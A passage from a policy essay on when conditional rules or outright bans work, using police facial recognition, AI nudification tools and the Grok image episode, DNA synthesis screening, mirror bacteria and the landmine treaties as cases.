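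Watchlists deserve the closest attention because they can change without any new law or equipment. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival in London, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching orders or notification requirements. The police may have had good reasons to check all 86, but they found no grounds for such an arrest in the other 79 cases. A list that began with wanted people had come to include people under supervision. To track this kind of change, an auditor could publish how many people were on the list for each deployment because a court or the police wanted them arrested, and how many were on it for other reasons.

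Counting only official searches can understate how much police use facial recognition. The audit that found 19 requests in New Orleans in 2023 did not mention Project NOLA, which was sending alerts to officers' phones that year. A useful count would include tips, alerts and results from other agencies, whether or not an officer asked for them.

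## How many could break the rule cheaply? Nudification tools and DNA synthesis

New Orleans officers could get an alert from Project NOLA for free and with almost no effort. When each additional use of a technology takes so little money and effort, these no longer limit how often each person breaks the rule, and many more people can break it.

Nudifiers, tools that turn photographs of real people into sexual images, are an example of the first effect. People used to have to find a capable tool, upload a photograph, generate the image in private and post it elsewhere. As Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou explain in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), the chatbot Grok reduced this to one step on the social network X. A user could reply to a woman's photograph with a request, and Grok would post the result publicly.

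The second effect strains enforcement. If the police can bring 100 cases a year, at most 10% of 1,000 violations lead to a case. With 100,000 violations, at most 0.1% do, and the penalty needed to deter each violator rises a hundredfold.

### The arithmetic of many holders

Suppose each holder of a technology has a 1% chance of breaking the rule in a given year, independently of the others. With *n* holders, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 4.9% with 5 holders, about 50% with 69 and 99.996% with 1,000. To make 1,000 holders as safe as 5, a regulator would have to make each of them 200 times less likely to break the rule.

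How much this matters depends on the harm. If one violation could start an epidemic, the chance of at least one violation matters most. If harm adds up case by case, as with litter or shoplifting, the expected number of violations matters more, and it grows only in proportion to the number of holders. A rule that halves shoplifting prevents half the losses, but halving each holder's risk in the example would still leave a 99.3% chance that at least one of the 1,000 breaks the rule.

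A chokepoint is a scarce input or supplier that most users must rely on, and it can offset a large number of people who could break the rule. If all 1,000 people need the same supplier, for example, it can recognise and refuse some of the forbidden requests.

| Share of forbidden requests refused | Expected violations a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 99.996% |
| 90% | 1 | 63% |
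| 99% | 0.1 | 9.5% |

Refusing 90% of requests would be a great success if the harm builds up over many violations, but disaster would still be likely if one violation is enough to cause it. Holders of a tool also rarely act independently of one another. If misusing it becomes a trend, there can be thousands of violations in a week, as happened on X.

### The Grok episode

On 31 December 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok and owns X, posted a Grok-generated image of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. They used two AI models to sort 525,000 of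 the posts and checked a selection by hand.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated just over three million sexualised images, including more than 23,000 of children. It extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images, 101 of which were sexualised images of children. Its total is higher partly because it also counted images of men and children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts the rate at about 190 images a minute over the eleven days studied. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal attire in 53% of a separate set of over 20,000 images.

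None of these figures is limited to nude images or to images made without consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, for example, also counted images of people in swimwear. But even a much stricter count would probably far exceed the 43,000 videos that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted at its peak in 2023.

X limited Grok's image creation to paying users on 8 January, which cut the number of images significantly. Less than a week later, it barred requests for images of real people in revealing clothing. Grok then mostly stopped producing images of people in bikinis but still produced images of them in leotards, and the limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website.

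After X imposed its limits, Fontana and colleagues collected two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026 and examined about 50,000 in which it had made an image. About 3% contained a sexualised image of a real person made without consent. Most targets appeared to be women, and nearly a quarter were private individuals. The drop from 41% to 3% overstates the effect of X's limits, because the studies used different definitions and the trend may have been fading anyway. Still, one company was able to reduce the number of these images within days because every public request passed through its system.

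### Why consent and takedown rules looked too weak

A natural conditional rule would allow these tools only with the consent of the person in the photograph. Websites can claim to follow it by asking users to tick a box, but a ticked box doesn't show that the person consented, and that person may never learn that the photograph exists. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) describes a test in which reporters gave ten popular sites a realistic AI-generated picture of a person. None rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. The picture didn't show a real person, so the test doesn't prove that the sites broke the law, but it suggests that they check very little.

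Another option is to punish people who publish the images and to make platforms remove them. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, objected that this approach acts only after the harm, relies on victims to find and report the images, and puts the strongest duties on large platforms although most of the material is on small sites. They searched 200 websites for all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to sexual deepfakes. This broad count includes eight members, all women, for whom they found manipulated images online, and another 22 who appeared on pages that placed a link to a nudifier beside their biography or portrait.

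Some of the failure comes from weak rules, which lawmakers could fix. Fontana and colleagues cite an experiment in which X removed no non-consensual sexual images within three weeks when they were reported as such, but removed them quickly when the complaint was about copyright. Britain's new law includes a 48-hour removal deadline and personal criminal liability for people who fail to comply, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*. But removal rules cannot help when someone never posts the image they make, or shows it only to a few classmates.

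Governments can also prosecute the users. Creating or requesting such an image of an adult has been an offence in Britain since 6 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The offence covers private images, but the police have to find users one at a time, and there may be very many. In their *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026), two British ministers explained that a further offence would instead target the people and companies that design and supply the tools. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, gave a similar reason for the EU's ban, calling removal after the harm "not nearly enough".

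### What the EU and the UK adopted

The Council, where member states' governments sit, and the European Parliament each added a version of the EU ban to the Commission's original proposal of November 2025, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Parliament passed the final text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament passed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

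Both new laws regulate the tools, but they set different limits. The table gives the rules for images of adults in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* and Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, whose offence applies in England and Wales.

| | EU | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden acts | Putting such a system on the market or into service, or using it to make the images | Making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply an image generator |
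| General-purpose tools | Banned if they foreseeably and repeatably produce the images and lack adequate safeguards | Covered if a reasonable person would consider that someone made or supplied them for this use |
| Consent | Allows images made with the person's explicit consent | Gives a defence to a supplier who took all reasonable steps to prevent images without consent |
| Maximum penalty | €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide turnover if that is higher | Three years in prison, a fine or both |
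| In force from | 2 December 2026 | 29 June 2026 |

The EU prohibition covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity. It leaves out partly nude images that reveal no intimate parts, so it would not cover many of the bikini pictures from January. The ban on using these tools applies to "deployers", which the AI Act defines to exclude anyone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who uses AI at home to undress a classmate in a photograph is therefore subject to national criminal law instead.

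Hanson and Levitt wrote that the British offence would cover all generators of intimate images, whether or not the people shown had agreed. The defence in the Act makes the offence considerably less strict. Under the classification used for Article 5's police provision, both laws contain a conditional rule for images of adults, since a supplier with adequate safeguards may stay in business. For a tool intended to make such images, the EU expects a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown, which is a much stricter condition than a tick box.

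The rules on child sexual abuse images are closer to a categorical ban, because consent makes no difference. The EU allows exceptions only where national law recognises a right to handle such material, as in police investigations and safety testing. Britain's offence, in the section *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, covers possessing a tool for generating such images as well as making or supplying one. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the offence closes a gap, because models optimised to produce this material were not previously illegal.

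### What a ban on the tools can reach

Most nudifiers that attract a mass audience depend on other companies. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, app stores are often the main way users reach them. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to prevent the spread of such tools. A study summarised in Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026) traced the services behind 38 sites devoted to deepfake abuse. The most common providers were Cloudflare for hosting, Google for security certificates and advertising, and Proton Mail for email.

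Authorities can also seize the sites. Cole (2026) reports in *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* that in September 2026 New York prosecutors seized twelve sites that carried sexual images of 1,200 people. Shultz and colleagues want the law to require app stores, payment providers, hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve. A regulator could then deal with a few dozen firms it can identify and locate instead of millions of users.

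The maximum EU fine is already high for this industry. Mantzarlis (2025), in *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, estimated that the whole industry earned up to $36 million a year, which is roughly what one maximum fine could take. But regulators will struggle to collect a fine from an operator they can't identify or reach. They can identify and reach companies such as Apple and Google, which is another reason to put duties on them.

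Nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the day the EU ban began to apply. Together the ten had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. The tenth, which operated under Estonian law, appeared to be offline, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). The Austrian Green MEP Lena Schilling compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". One day is too short to judge the law, but few of these operators withdrew in advance for fear of it.

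A ban on supply has much less effect on software that people run privately. At least two of the ten sites sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Anyone with a suitable computer can keep a copy of such a model and use it without an app store, a payment or a host. The British offence for adult images doesn't cover possession. Extending it to possession would let police bring charges after searching a computer, but they would still need another way to find out whose computer to search.

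Fontana and colleagues also cite research which found that a new US law did not suppress the making of such images on three forums. Forum members may be more determined than people who follow an advertisement to a website, so the finding doesn't rule out a larger effect on casual users. A ban that stops only casual users would still spare many victims, because each image harms a particular person.

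### DNA synthesis passes through suppliers

Biologists buy DNA by sending a company the sequence they want, written in chemical letters called bases, and the company mails them the molecule. The price of a made-to-order gene has fallen from several dollars a base around 2000 to less than ten cents. Cheap DNA speeds up work on vaccines, crops and industrial enzymes, but it could also help someone make a dangerous virus or toxin. One success might be enough for a catastrophe, so the relevant number is the chance of at least one violation.

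Falling prices brought in many more customers, but most of them still order from a limited number of specialised companies. Those companies can compare each requested sequence with the genes of known pathogens and toxins, check who the customer is, and ask an expert to review any order that raises concern. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which leading suppliers founded in 2009, has its members screen both orders and customers. The consortium estimates that its members hold about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

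Governments have made only partial use of this chokepoint.

| Place | Main measure | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A 2024 framework tied to federal research money, alongside older voluntary guidance | Researchers who buy with federal money, and suppliers only through those customers |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance published in October 2024 | Nobody, because it is voluntary |
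| EU | A screening duty in the Biotech Act, which the Commission proposed in December 2025 | Suppliers and makers of synthesis machines, if Parliament and the Council adopt it |

The American framework has been in doubt since May 2025, when President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace it within 90 days. The office missed that deadline. Many suppliers still screen because they belong to the consortium or want to protect their reputation. But a competitor that skips the checks saves money, and a voluntary system doesn't stop it from undercutting the companies that screen. Legally requiring every supplier to screen would remove that advantage, and regulators could check compliance by placing test orders.

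Screening DNA orders works better than checking consent for nudification tools, because a requested sequence gives some indication of how it could be used, while a photograph doesn't show whether the person in it consented. But vaccine researchers order some of the same sequences that a supplier ought to question, so the supplier also has to judge the customer. Turning DNA into a working pathogen also takes laboratory skill, so far fewer people could cause a disaster than could place an order.

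### Desktop machines

Laboratories can now buy benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA on site. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warned in 2023 that these machines could move synthesis away from the companies that screen orders. Today's machines don't replace those companies for most work, but they are improving.

The number of places where screening can fail would then grow. If ten suppliers each have a 1% chance a year of letting through a dangerous order, the chance of at least one failure is about 10%. With 1,000 machines that each carry the same risk, the chance is again 99.996%. Most machine owners are legitimate researchers, so the true risk per machine should be much lower than 1%, but nobody has a good estimate.

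A regulator could keep part of the chokepoint by having the machines' manufacturers verify every buyer and build in sequence screening. Both the American framework and the British guidance include measures of this kind, and export controls already apply to some of the more capable machines. The manufacturers' checks would be less secure than a DNA supplier's, because the machine sits in the customer's laboratory, where no outsider reviews an unusual request. They would be easiest to introduce while few companies make the machines and few laboratories own one.

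Price alone therefore doesn't decide whether conditions can work. If the price of made-to-order DNA halved again, every new customer would still have to go through a supplier. Raising the price of a nudification website wouldn't stop someone from using a model they had already copied to a private computer. Low cost weakens a conditional rule far more when there is no chokepoint, because the regulator then has to deter each user separately.

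## Can the first violation be undone? Mirror bacteria

Most conditional rules improve after people break them, because the regulator learns how the violator got round the rule and closes the gap. At a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the law professor Alta Charo pointed out that governments use this method for some goods but not others. Most foods go straight to market, and regulators withdraw them if a problem appears, whereas new drugs need approval first. Regulating foods this way makes it easier for new companies to enter the market, but regulators act only after the harm has begun.

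Suppose a rule starts with a 10% chance of a serious violation each year, and each violation teaches the regulator enough to halve that chance. The average wait is 10 years for the first violation, another 20 for the second and another 40 for the third. Three violations in 70 years would be a good record for a rule about river pollution. But if the first violation does permanent damage worldwide, improving the rule afterwards can't undo it. To keep the chance of any violation below 1% over 30 years, the regulator would need to hold the annual risk to about 1 in 3,000 from the start, without having learned from any failures.

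Developers can sometimes build in a way to undo a technology's effects. Charo gave the example of gene drives, genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population. An American defence research programme works on ways to stop, slow or reverse them, and she compared this work to putting nets around a trampoline.

### What mirror bacteria would be

Many of life's molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things overwhelmingly use one form of each. Their DNA is right-handed, for example, and the amino acids in their proteins are left-handed. Handedness matters because these molecules work by fitting together, and a molecule's mirror image usually won't fit where the original does.

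A mirror bacterium would be a bacterium with all of these molecules reversed. Its parts would fit one another, so it should work much like an ordinary bacterium, but they would not fit the molecules of other living things. Nobody has made one. RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) estimates that scientists might be able to make one in 10 to 30 years. Chemists already make mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce by themselves.

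Some scientists used to see the mismatch as a safety feature. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* reports that the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis imagined mirror life as a self-contained system that would not affect other organisms. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million to two universities to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

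In December 2024, 38 scientists published the opposite conclusion in *Science*, in a paper titled *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024). They argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria, because the mismatch could protect them from the organisms that normally keep bacteria in check. Some of the scientists had worked towards mirror life themselves.

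They feared that immune systems would respond too weakly. The body's first defences recognise microbes by molecules that fit its receptors. *Microbial Primer* explains that nearly all the known molecules of this kind have a handedness, so their mirror versions probably wouldn't trigger a response. Antibodies could in principle bind to mirror molecules, but the body usually prepares an antibody response by cutting up a microbe's proteins and displaying the pieces, and its enzymes would struggle to cut mirror proteins. James Smith of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that grew out of the Science article, told the National Academies workshop that people born without just one important immune pathway often die young. Mirror bacteria might evade several of these pathways in many species.

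Predators might not stop them either. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria almost certainly could not infect mirror ones. Mirror bacteria could not digest much of what ordinary bacteria eat, but some nutrients have no handedness, so the mirror bacteria might survive in the wild and keep infecting people, animals and crops.

These predictions are all inferred from how known molecules behave. Michael Kay, one of the scientists behind the warning, said they did not have enough information for "a definitive estimate of what the risk would be" (IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity*). The prediction about viruses is the firmest, because viruses have to fit the cells they infect. The immune prediction is less certain, partly because the sugars on cell surfaces vary more in handedness than proteins do, so a mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger reaction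 than isolated mirror proteins. Workshop participants also disagreed about whether mirror bacteria could compete with natural ones for food, so they might not thrive even without natural enemies.

### After a first release

If the scientists are right, a release would be close to permanent. They thought treatments for people might be feasible but hard to supply to everyone who needed them, and treatments would not protect wild plants and animals. Releasing mirror viruses to attack the bacteria would have "little realistic prospect of averting these large and irreversible harms", according to their technical report, as quoted by Micah Hanks. Ting Zhu, a biologist at Westlake University in China whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, is more hopeful. Zhu (2025) suggested in Nature that mirror enzymes could one day detect and break down mirror organisms in the environment. Nobody has shown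 that this would work across an ocean or a continent.

The strongest conditional rule would probably allow mirror bacteria only in a few licensed high-security laboratories, and only if the bacteria depended on a nutrient that doesn't exist outside the laboratory. This would make escaped bacteria less likely to spread. But if ten laboratories each had a 0.1% chance of a damaging release each year, the chance of at least one over 30 years would still be about 26%. The true rate is unknown. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale told the workshop that nobody can be sure laboratories report all their accidents, and that containment protocols have not changed for more than 25 years.

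Deliberate misuse is harder to prevent, because someone who wanted a weapon could try to remove the built-in safeguard. The Science group found no containment measure that would reliably stop such a person. Creating the organism in a laboratory would also be hard to undo even if it never escaped, because the knowledge needed to reproduce it could spread quickly, as RAND warns in the introduction to its US strategy on mirror life.

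### Where to draw the line

The main proposal is a categorical ban on creating living mirror cells, while still allowing work on mirror molecules. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* draws the same distinction, rating the risks of the molecules as low and those of a self-replicating organism as "extraordinarily high". It is harder to decide whether to ban any of the work in between.

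Much of that dispute concerns a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. Andrew Ellington, a workshop participant, suggested that making one might be a red line, although others thought it would still be very hard to get from a mirror ribosome to a living cell. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, would rather nobody made one, but he said he could accept its use in drug manufacture if nobody ever put it into a cell (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*). That would be a conditional rule, and an overseer would have to keep checking how the ribosome's owners used it.

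| Where work would stop | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At any project that aims to create a mirror cell | Forbids almost no useful research | Researchers can conceal their aim or change it later |
| At a mirror ribosome | Acts well before a living cell exists | Gives up a tool that could speed up drug discovery |
| At a review, once someone builds an ordinary self-replicating cell from parts | Allows time to gather evidence | Leaves the final rule unwritten until then |
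| At the living mirror cell itself | Easy to define | An overseer may find the violation only after it is complete |

Inspectors would struggle to detect the early stages of a violation, because dozens of groups already make mirror molecules for legitimate reasons. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, expect few reliable warning signs. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* proposes a test based on polarised light, but it could detect the organism only after someone had created it.

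Funding is easier to track. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, estimated that creating mirror bacteria might take more than ten years, though an investment of $500 million to $1 billion could shorten that. They knew of nobody who was trying. No laboratory can do it today, and one that tried would need a rich backer, so large funders could block the work by refusing to pay for it. Zhu's group needed nearly four years to make a single mirror protein fragment, then the longest reported, which suggests how slow the work is. The UN board warns, however, that further progress could cut the cost and let more groups try.

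### Recommendations and pledges

In 2025, scientists at a biotechnology conference at Asilomar, California, in effect asked for a moratorium by signing a statement that nobody should create mirror life until there is convincing evidence that the severe dangers are absent. The same year, a precautionary global moratorium won the backing of UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee, though Charo noted that it had no means of enforcement. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety supported the main findings of the Science group and saw value in continued research on mirror molecules for medicine.

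Funders have gone further than governments. Several US funders have said they will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life. Britain's public research funder, UKRI, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. In February 2026 Ireland saw no sign of a moratorium on direct work towards mirror life. This disappointed Fady, who considers such a limit "a simple ask".

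The UN board has called for international action to set red lines, for example through a dedicated global forum. At a panel reported in *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (GESDA, 2026), Gérard Escher, an adviser to GESDA, a Geneva science foundation, preferred a few narrow limits to a sweeping global framework. In July, Kalra and colleagues urged the United States to commit to never developing mirror life, even if it suspected a rival of doing so, and to work with China on shared restraint. They reasoned that a mirror organism would endanger everyone, whoever made it. Most of these measures are still recommendations, and the funders' pledges bind only those funders.

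### The case against early limits

Zhu's main objection is that the danger is too distant and uncertain to justify halting basic research. Scientists cannot yet assemble even an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts, and Evans (2025) questions whether mirror life is possible at all. Zhu compared early limits to banning alternating current long before cities had electricity. He argued that if such a remote possibility justified a moratorium, governments would also have to restrict much of chemistry, physics and computer science.

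He also worries about medicine. Mirror molecules resist breakdown in the body and tend to provoke a milder immune response, so a dose can last longer. Companies and laboratories are developing dozens of them as possible drugs for cancer, infections and other diseases. Sven Klussmann, who founded a company in the field, warned against restricting research "too early" (Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*).

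Charo's history of earlier bans supports some of this caution. Bans on human cloning in the 1990s often covered laboratory work that could never have produced a child, because they defined cloning badly. In 2016 the US government's annual threat assessment listed gene editing as a weapon of mass destruction. Later assessments downgraded it to a technology to watch and eventually dropped it.

These objections are much stronger against limits on mirror molecules than against a ban on living mirror cells. Chemists can make the molecules without a cell, so Cuéllar and colleagues thought a ban on the cells need not unduly hinder useful research. The ban might still give up some benefits. *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes a symposium in Japan where one speaker argued that creating mirror life would speed up the development of drugs and new materials.

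### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can easily change its course but don't know enough about its effects to tell whether they should. By the time the effects are clear, companies and jobs depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

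Zhu emphasises how little anyone knows, while Cuéllar and colleagues emphasise that acting would sacrifice little. No company sells mirror bacteria and no patient depends on them, so a ban would be least disruptive now. By contrast, governments began negotiating over atomic energy only after the United States had dropped two bombs, when many countries wanted to keep the option of building their own.

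Zhu would postpone the decision until someone assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell. He expects a mirror version to be so much harder to make that governments would still have time to write rules. This could work if he is right about the difficulty and governments move quickly, but they have discussed inspections for biological weapons since the 1990s without agreeing on any. They could start drafting rules now and review them when someone assembles the ordinary cell.

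Collingridge advised favouring decisions that people can correct later. A legislature can repeal a ban if the danger proves small, but nobody could remove mirror bacteria from the sea. A ban could also do permanent harm if it delayed a drug and patients died waiting, which is a good reason to keep it narrow.

### When irreversibility is a good argument

Suppose a ban costs 100 and would prevent a loss of 1,000,000 if the fear behind it is correct. The ban is worthwhile if the chance that the fear is correct exceeds 1 in 10,000. But anyone can use this reasoning to justify banning anything by imagining a large enough loss.

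At the workshop, Imperiale proposed judging risky experiments by their benefits, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the work could be done safely. Gerald Epstein of RAND objected that this was not enough if the risk was "credibly ending multicellular life on Earth". Imperiale agreed that no benefit could outweigh a clear risk of that kind. Much therefore depends on what makes such a claim credible. Zhu's two comparisons, with alternating current and with the gene cloning that led to insulin-producing bacteria, are useful tests.

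| What to ask | Mirror bacteria | Alternating current | Early gene cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the harm grow after people stopped? | Yes, if the bacteria could live in the wild | No, an operator can cut the power | Possibly, because altered bacteria reproduce |
| Is there a specific reason why existing defences would fail? | Yes, many depend on handedness | No | Not in general, because predators and immune systems still recognise the bacteria |
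| Would a ban on the dangerous step spare most of the benefits? | Probably, because chemists can make the molecules without it | No | No, because the altered bacteria make the drug |

Gene cloning is the more serious comparison. Some American states and cities restricted or prohibited certain cloning work in the 1970s, and their fears were not absurd. A well-reasoned fear can still be wrong, so a ban should state what evidence would end it. Charo warned that a moratorium without such criteria is a disguised prohibition. The Asilomar statement sets a condition but does not specify who would judge the research or what result would be convincing.

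Fady's institute has drawn up experiments that could provide some of that evidence, for example on whether immune systems would recognise mirror bacteria. The experiments are designed not to bring anyone closer to making a mirror cell. A strong immune response to the mirror components would weaken one of the main reasons for the ban, though the bacteria might still escape their predators.

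## Would a ban hold better? Landmines and autonomous weapons

A conditional rule can do badly on the first five questions and still be a better choice than a ban, because most of the problems that make conditions fail also make bans fail. For example, a government that can hide how it uses spyware can often hide that it uses spyware at all.

### How bans and conditions fail

| Problem | Under a conditional rule | Under a ban |
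|---|---|---|
| Use is covert | A licensed user can exceed the limits unnoticed | A secret user can go unnoticed, though one device or invoice may prove a violation |
| Forbidden work looks like permitted work | Cheats hide among licensed users | Cheats hide among people who own similar lawful equipment |
| Permitted uses spread | Legislators add purposes one at a time | Legislators add exceptions or repeal the ban |
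| Breaking the rule is cheap | Inspectors have more users than they can check | Illegal sellers can supply anyone who still wants the technology |
| The first violation is permanent | One careless licence holder can cause it | One determined violator can cause it |

A ban can still hold better than conditional rules. Possession alone proves a violation, and once factories close, the technology becomes harder to buy even for people the ban doesn't bind. It may also become so stigmatized that governments avoid it even where the law allows it.

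A ban can also work less well than conditional rules. The people who most want the technology may carry on in secret, or turn to someone the ban doesn't cover, as police in San Francisco and Austin did. Countries that depend on a weapon may refuse to join a treaty against it. A ban ends licensing, and with it the registers and inspections through which the regulator learned who was using the technology and how.

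Whether a ban reduces harm more than conditions do can depend mostly on which countries refuse to join. Suppose a weapon causes 100 units of harm a year, and every country would accept conditions that cut the harm it causes by 40%. That leaves 60 units. A ban alone does better only if the countries that join and obey it were causing more than 40 of the 100 units. If they were causing only 20, then 80 remain. But if the countries outside the ban follow the conditions, the harm falls to 48 units (80 × 0.6), which is less than would remain under either rule alone.

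Anti-personnel mines are a good case for the comparison because governments have tried both kinds of rule on them.

### Conditions on mines, 1980 and 1996

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes close. It can keep working for years after the soldiers who laid it have left.

The first detailed international conditions on landmine use came in a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons. The protocol forbade armies to direct mines at civilians or lay them indiscriminately, and required them to record the location of pre-planned minefields. It provided no way to check compliance and applied only to international conflicts.

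Stephen Goose, in *International Law and Anti-Personnel Land Mines*, called these rules "completely ineffective". He cited an estimate that armies and armed groups laid 65 million new mines between 1983 and 1993, the protocol's first ten years in force. Goose worked for Human Rights Watch, which was campaigning for a ban. His account also suggests a narrower explanation. Fighters used mines mostly in civil wars, which the protocol didn't cover, and only 50 states had joined it by 1995. The 65 million mines are strong evidence that these rules were too weak, but not that every conditional rule would have been.

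Governments strengthened the protocol in May 1996. According to UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office, the new version also covers civil wars and sets these conditions:

- Ordinary detection equipment must be able to find every anti-personnel mine.
- An army must either keep its mines inside a marked and protected field or use mines that destroy and deactivate themselves.
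- Mines that aircraft, artillery or missiles scatter must always have both mechanisms.

*The Ottawa Mine Ban Convention* (Groves and Bromund, 2010) gives the technical standards. To count as detectable, a mine must contain at least eight grams of iron. At least 90% of self-destructing mines must blow themselves up within 30 days. A backup, such as a battery that runs down, must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. An army that scattered 10,000 such mines could therefore leave up to 1,000 live after 30 days and 10 after 120 days.

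Goose reports that before the 1995 talks in Vienna, negotiators were discussing a self-destruction failure rate of one in 1,000. By the end of the talks most had moved to one in 20, but some wanted one in 10, and that became the rule. Mines inside a marked field needed neither mechanism, so civilians there depended on the army to maintain the fence and eventually clear the ground.

Engineers could do much better than the rule required. Groves and Bromund cite US tests of about 67,000 mines in which 99.99% destroyed themselves. Those tests took place on proving grounds, and the self-destruct mechanism may fail more often in mud or after rough handling. Holding other armies to the American standard would also have been hard. Russia wanted 15 years to comply with the new requirements, and China, India, Mexico and Pakistan rejected a proposal for fact-finding missions.

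### Why governments chose a ban in 1997

Campaigners argued that the delay between laying a mine and its explosion made most conditions useless. The laws of war require a commander to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to weigh the military gain of an attack against the likely harm to civilians. Nobody can do that for a mine that may kill a farmer ten years later. Goose added that a flat ban would be easier to monitor than a mix of restrictions and would stigmatise anyone who kept making or using mines.

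The CCW works by consensus, so a single country could block a ban there. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to write a ban treaty outside the CCW and sign it by the end of 1997. Only about 50 had publicly supported a ban when he made the invitation, according to *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998). Maslen and Herby both worked for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and took part in the negotiations. The final talks allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority, and only governments that had already endorsed a ban could vote. In December 1997, 121 governments signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa.

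Members of the Mine Ban Treaty promise never to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined land. The negotiators refused an American request for an exception covering Korea, and the United States did not join. They also refused another country's request for an exception in "exceptional circumstances". Australia proposed an exemption for mines that could harm only combatants, which the negotiators turned down partly because they didn't believe such mines existed.

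The 1996 protocol covers mines "primarily designed" to be set off by a person, which lets a government argue that a mine's main purpose is something else. The ban's drafters removed that argument by deleting "primarily". Some ambiguity remains, because the definition still depends on what sets the mine off. The treaty prohibits a fragmentation mine with a tripwire but allows the same device if a soldier fires it by hand. An inspector who found one in a depot couldn't tell from the device alone how the army planned to use it.

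Governments also disagreed about verification. Some wanted inspections like those in disarmament treaties. The ICRC favoured as much verification as possible but urged governments not to let the issue hold up the ban, since states had largely respected earlier bans on poison gas and expanding bullets even though those bans had no verification. The final treaty relied mainly on yearly reports that governments write about themselves.

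### Results since 1999

The ban came into force in March 1999. Landmine Monitor (2025), the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, records that 94 member states have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Goose counted about 50 producing countries in the mid-1990s. The campaign still listed twelve in 2025, but only four of them appeared to be actively making or developing mines. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that the number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024.

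The rule against possession has also made some violations easy to see. Greece had to destroy its stock of mines by March 2008 and still had some in 2025, so it is in breach whatever it intends to do with them. But the breach has lasted well over a decade, so even an obvious violation may go unpunished.

The casualty record is less encouraging. Recorded yearly casualties fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013, then rose sharply as new wars began. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020. About 84% of them were civilians. The State Department's estimate of 26,000 victims a year in the 1990s is not a sound baseline for these totals because it tried to include unrecorded cases.

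These totals also include much more than the weapons that the ban took out of factories and depots.

| Cause of casualties in 2024 | People killed or injured | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Improvised mines set off by the victim | 2,077 | 33% |
| Manufactured anti-personnel mines | 1,540 | 25% |
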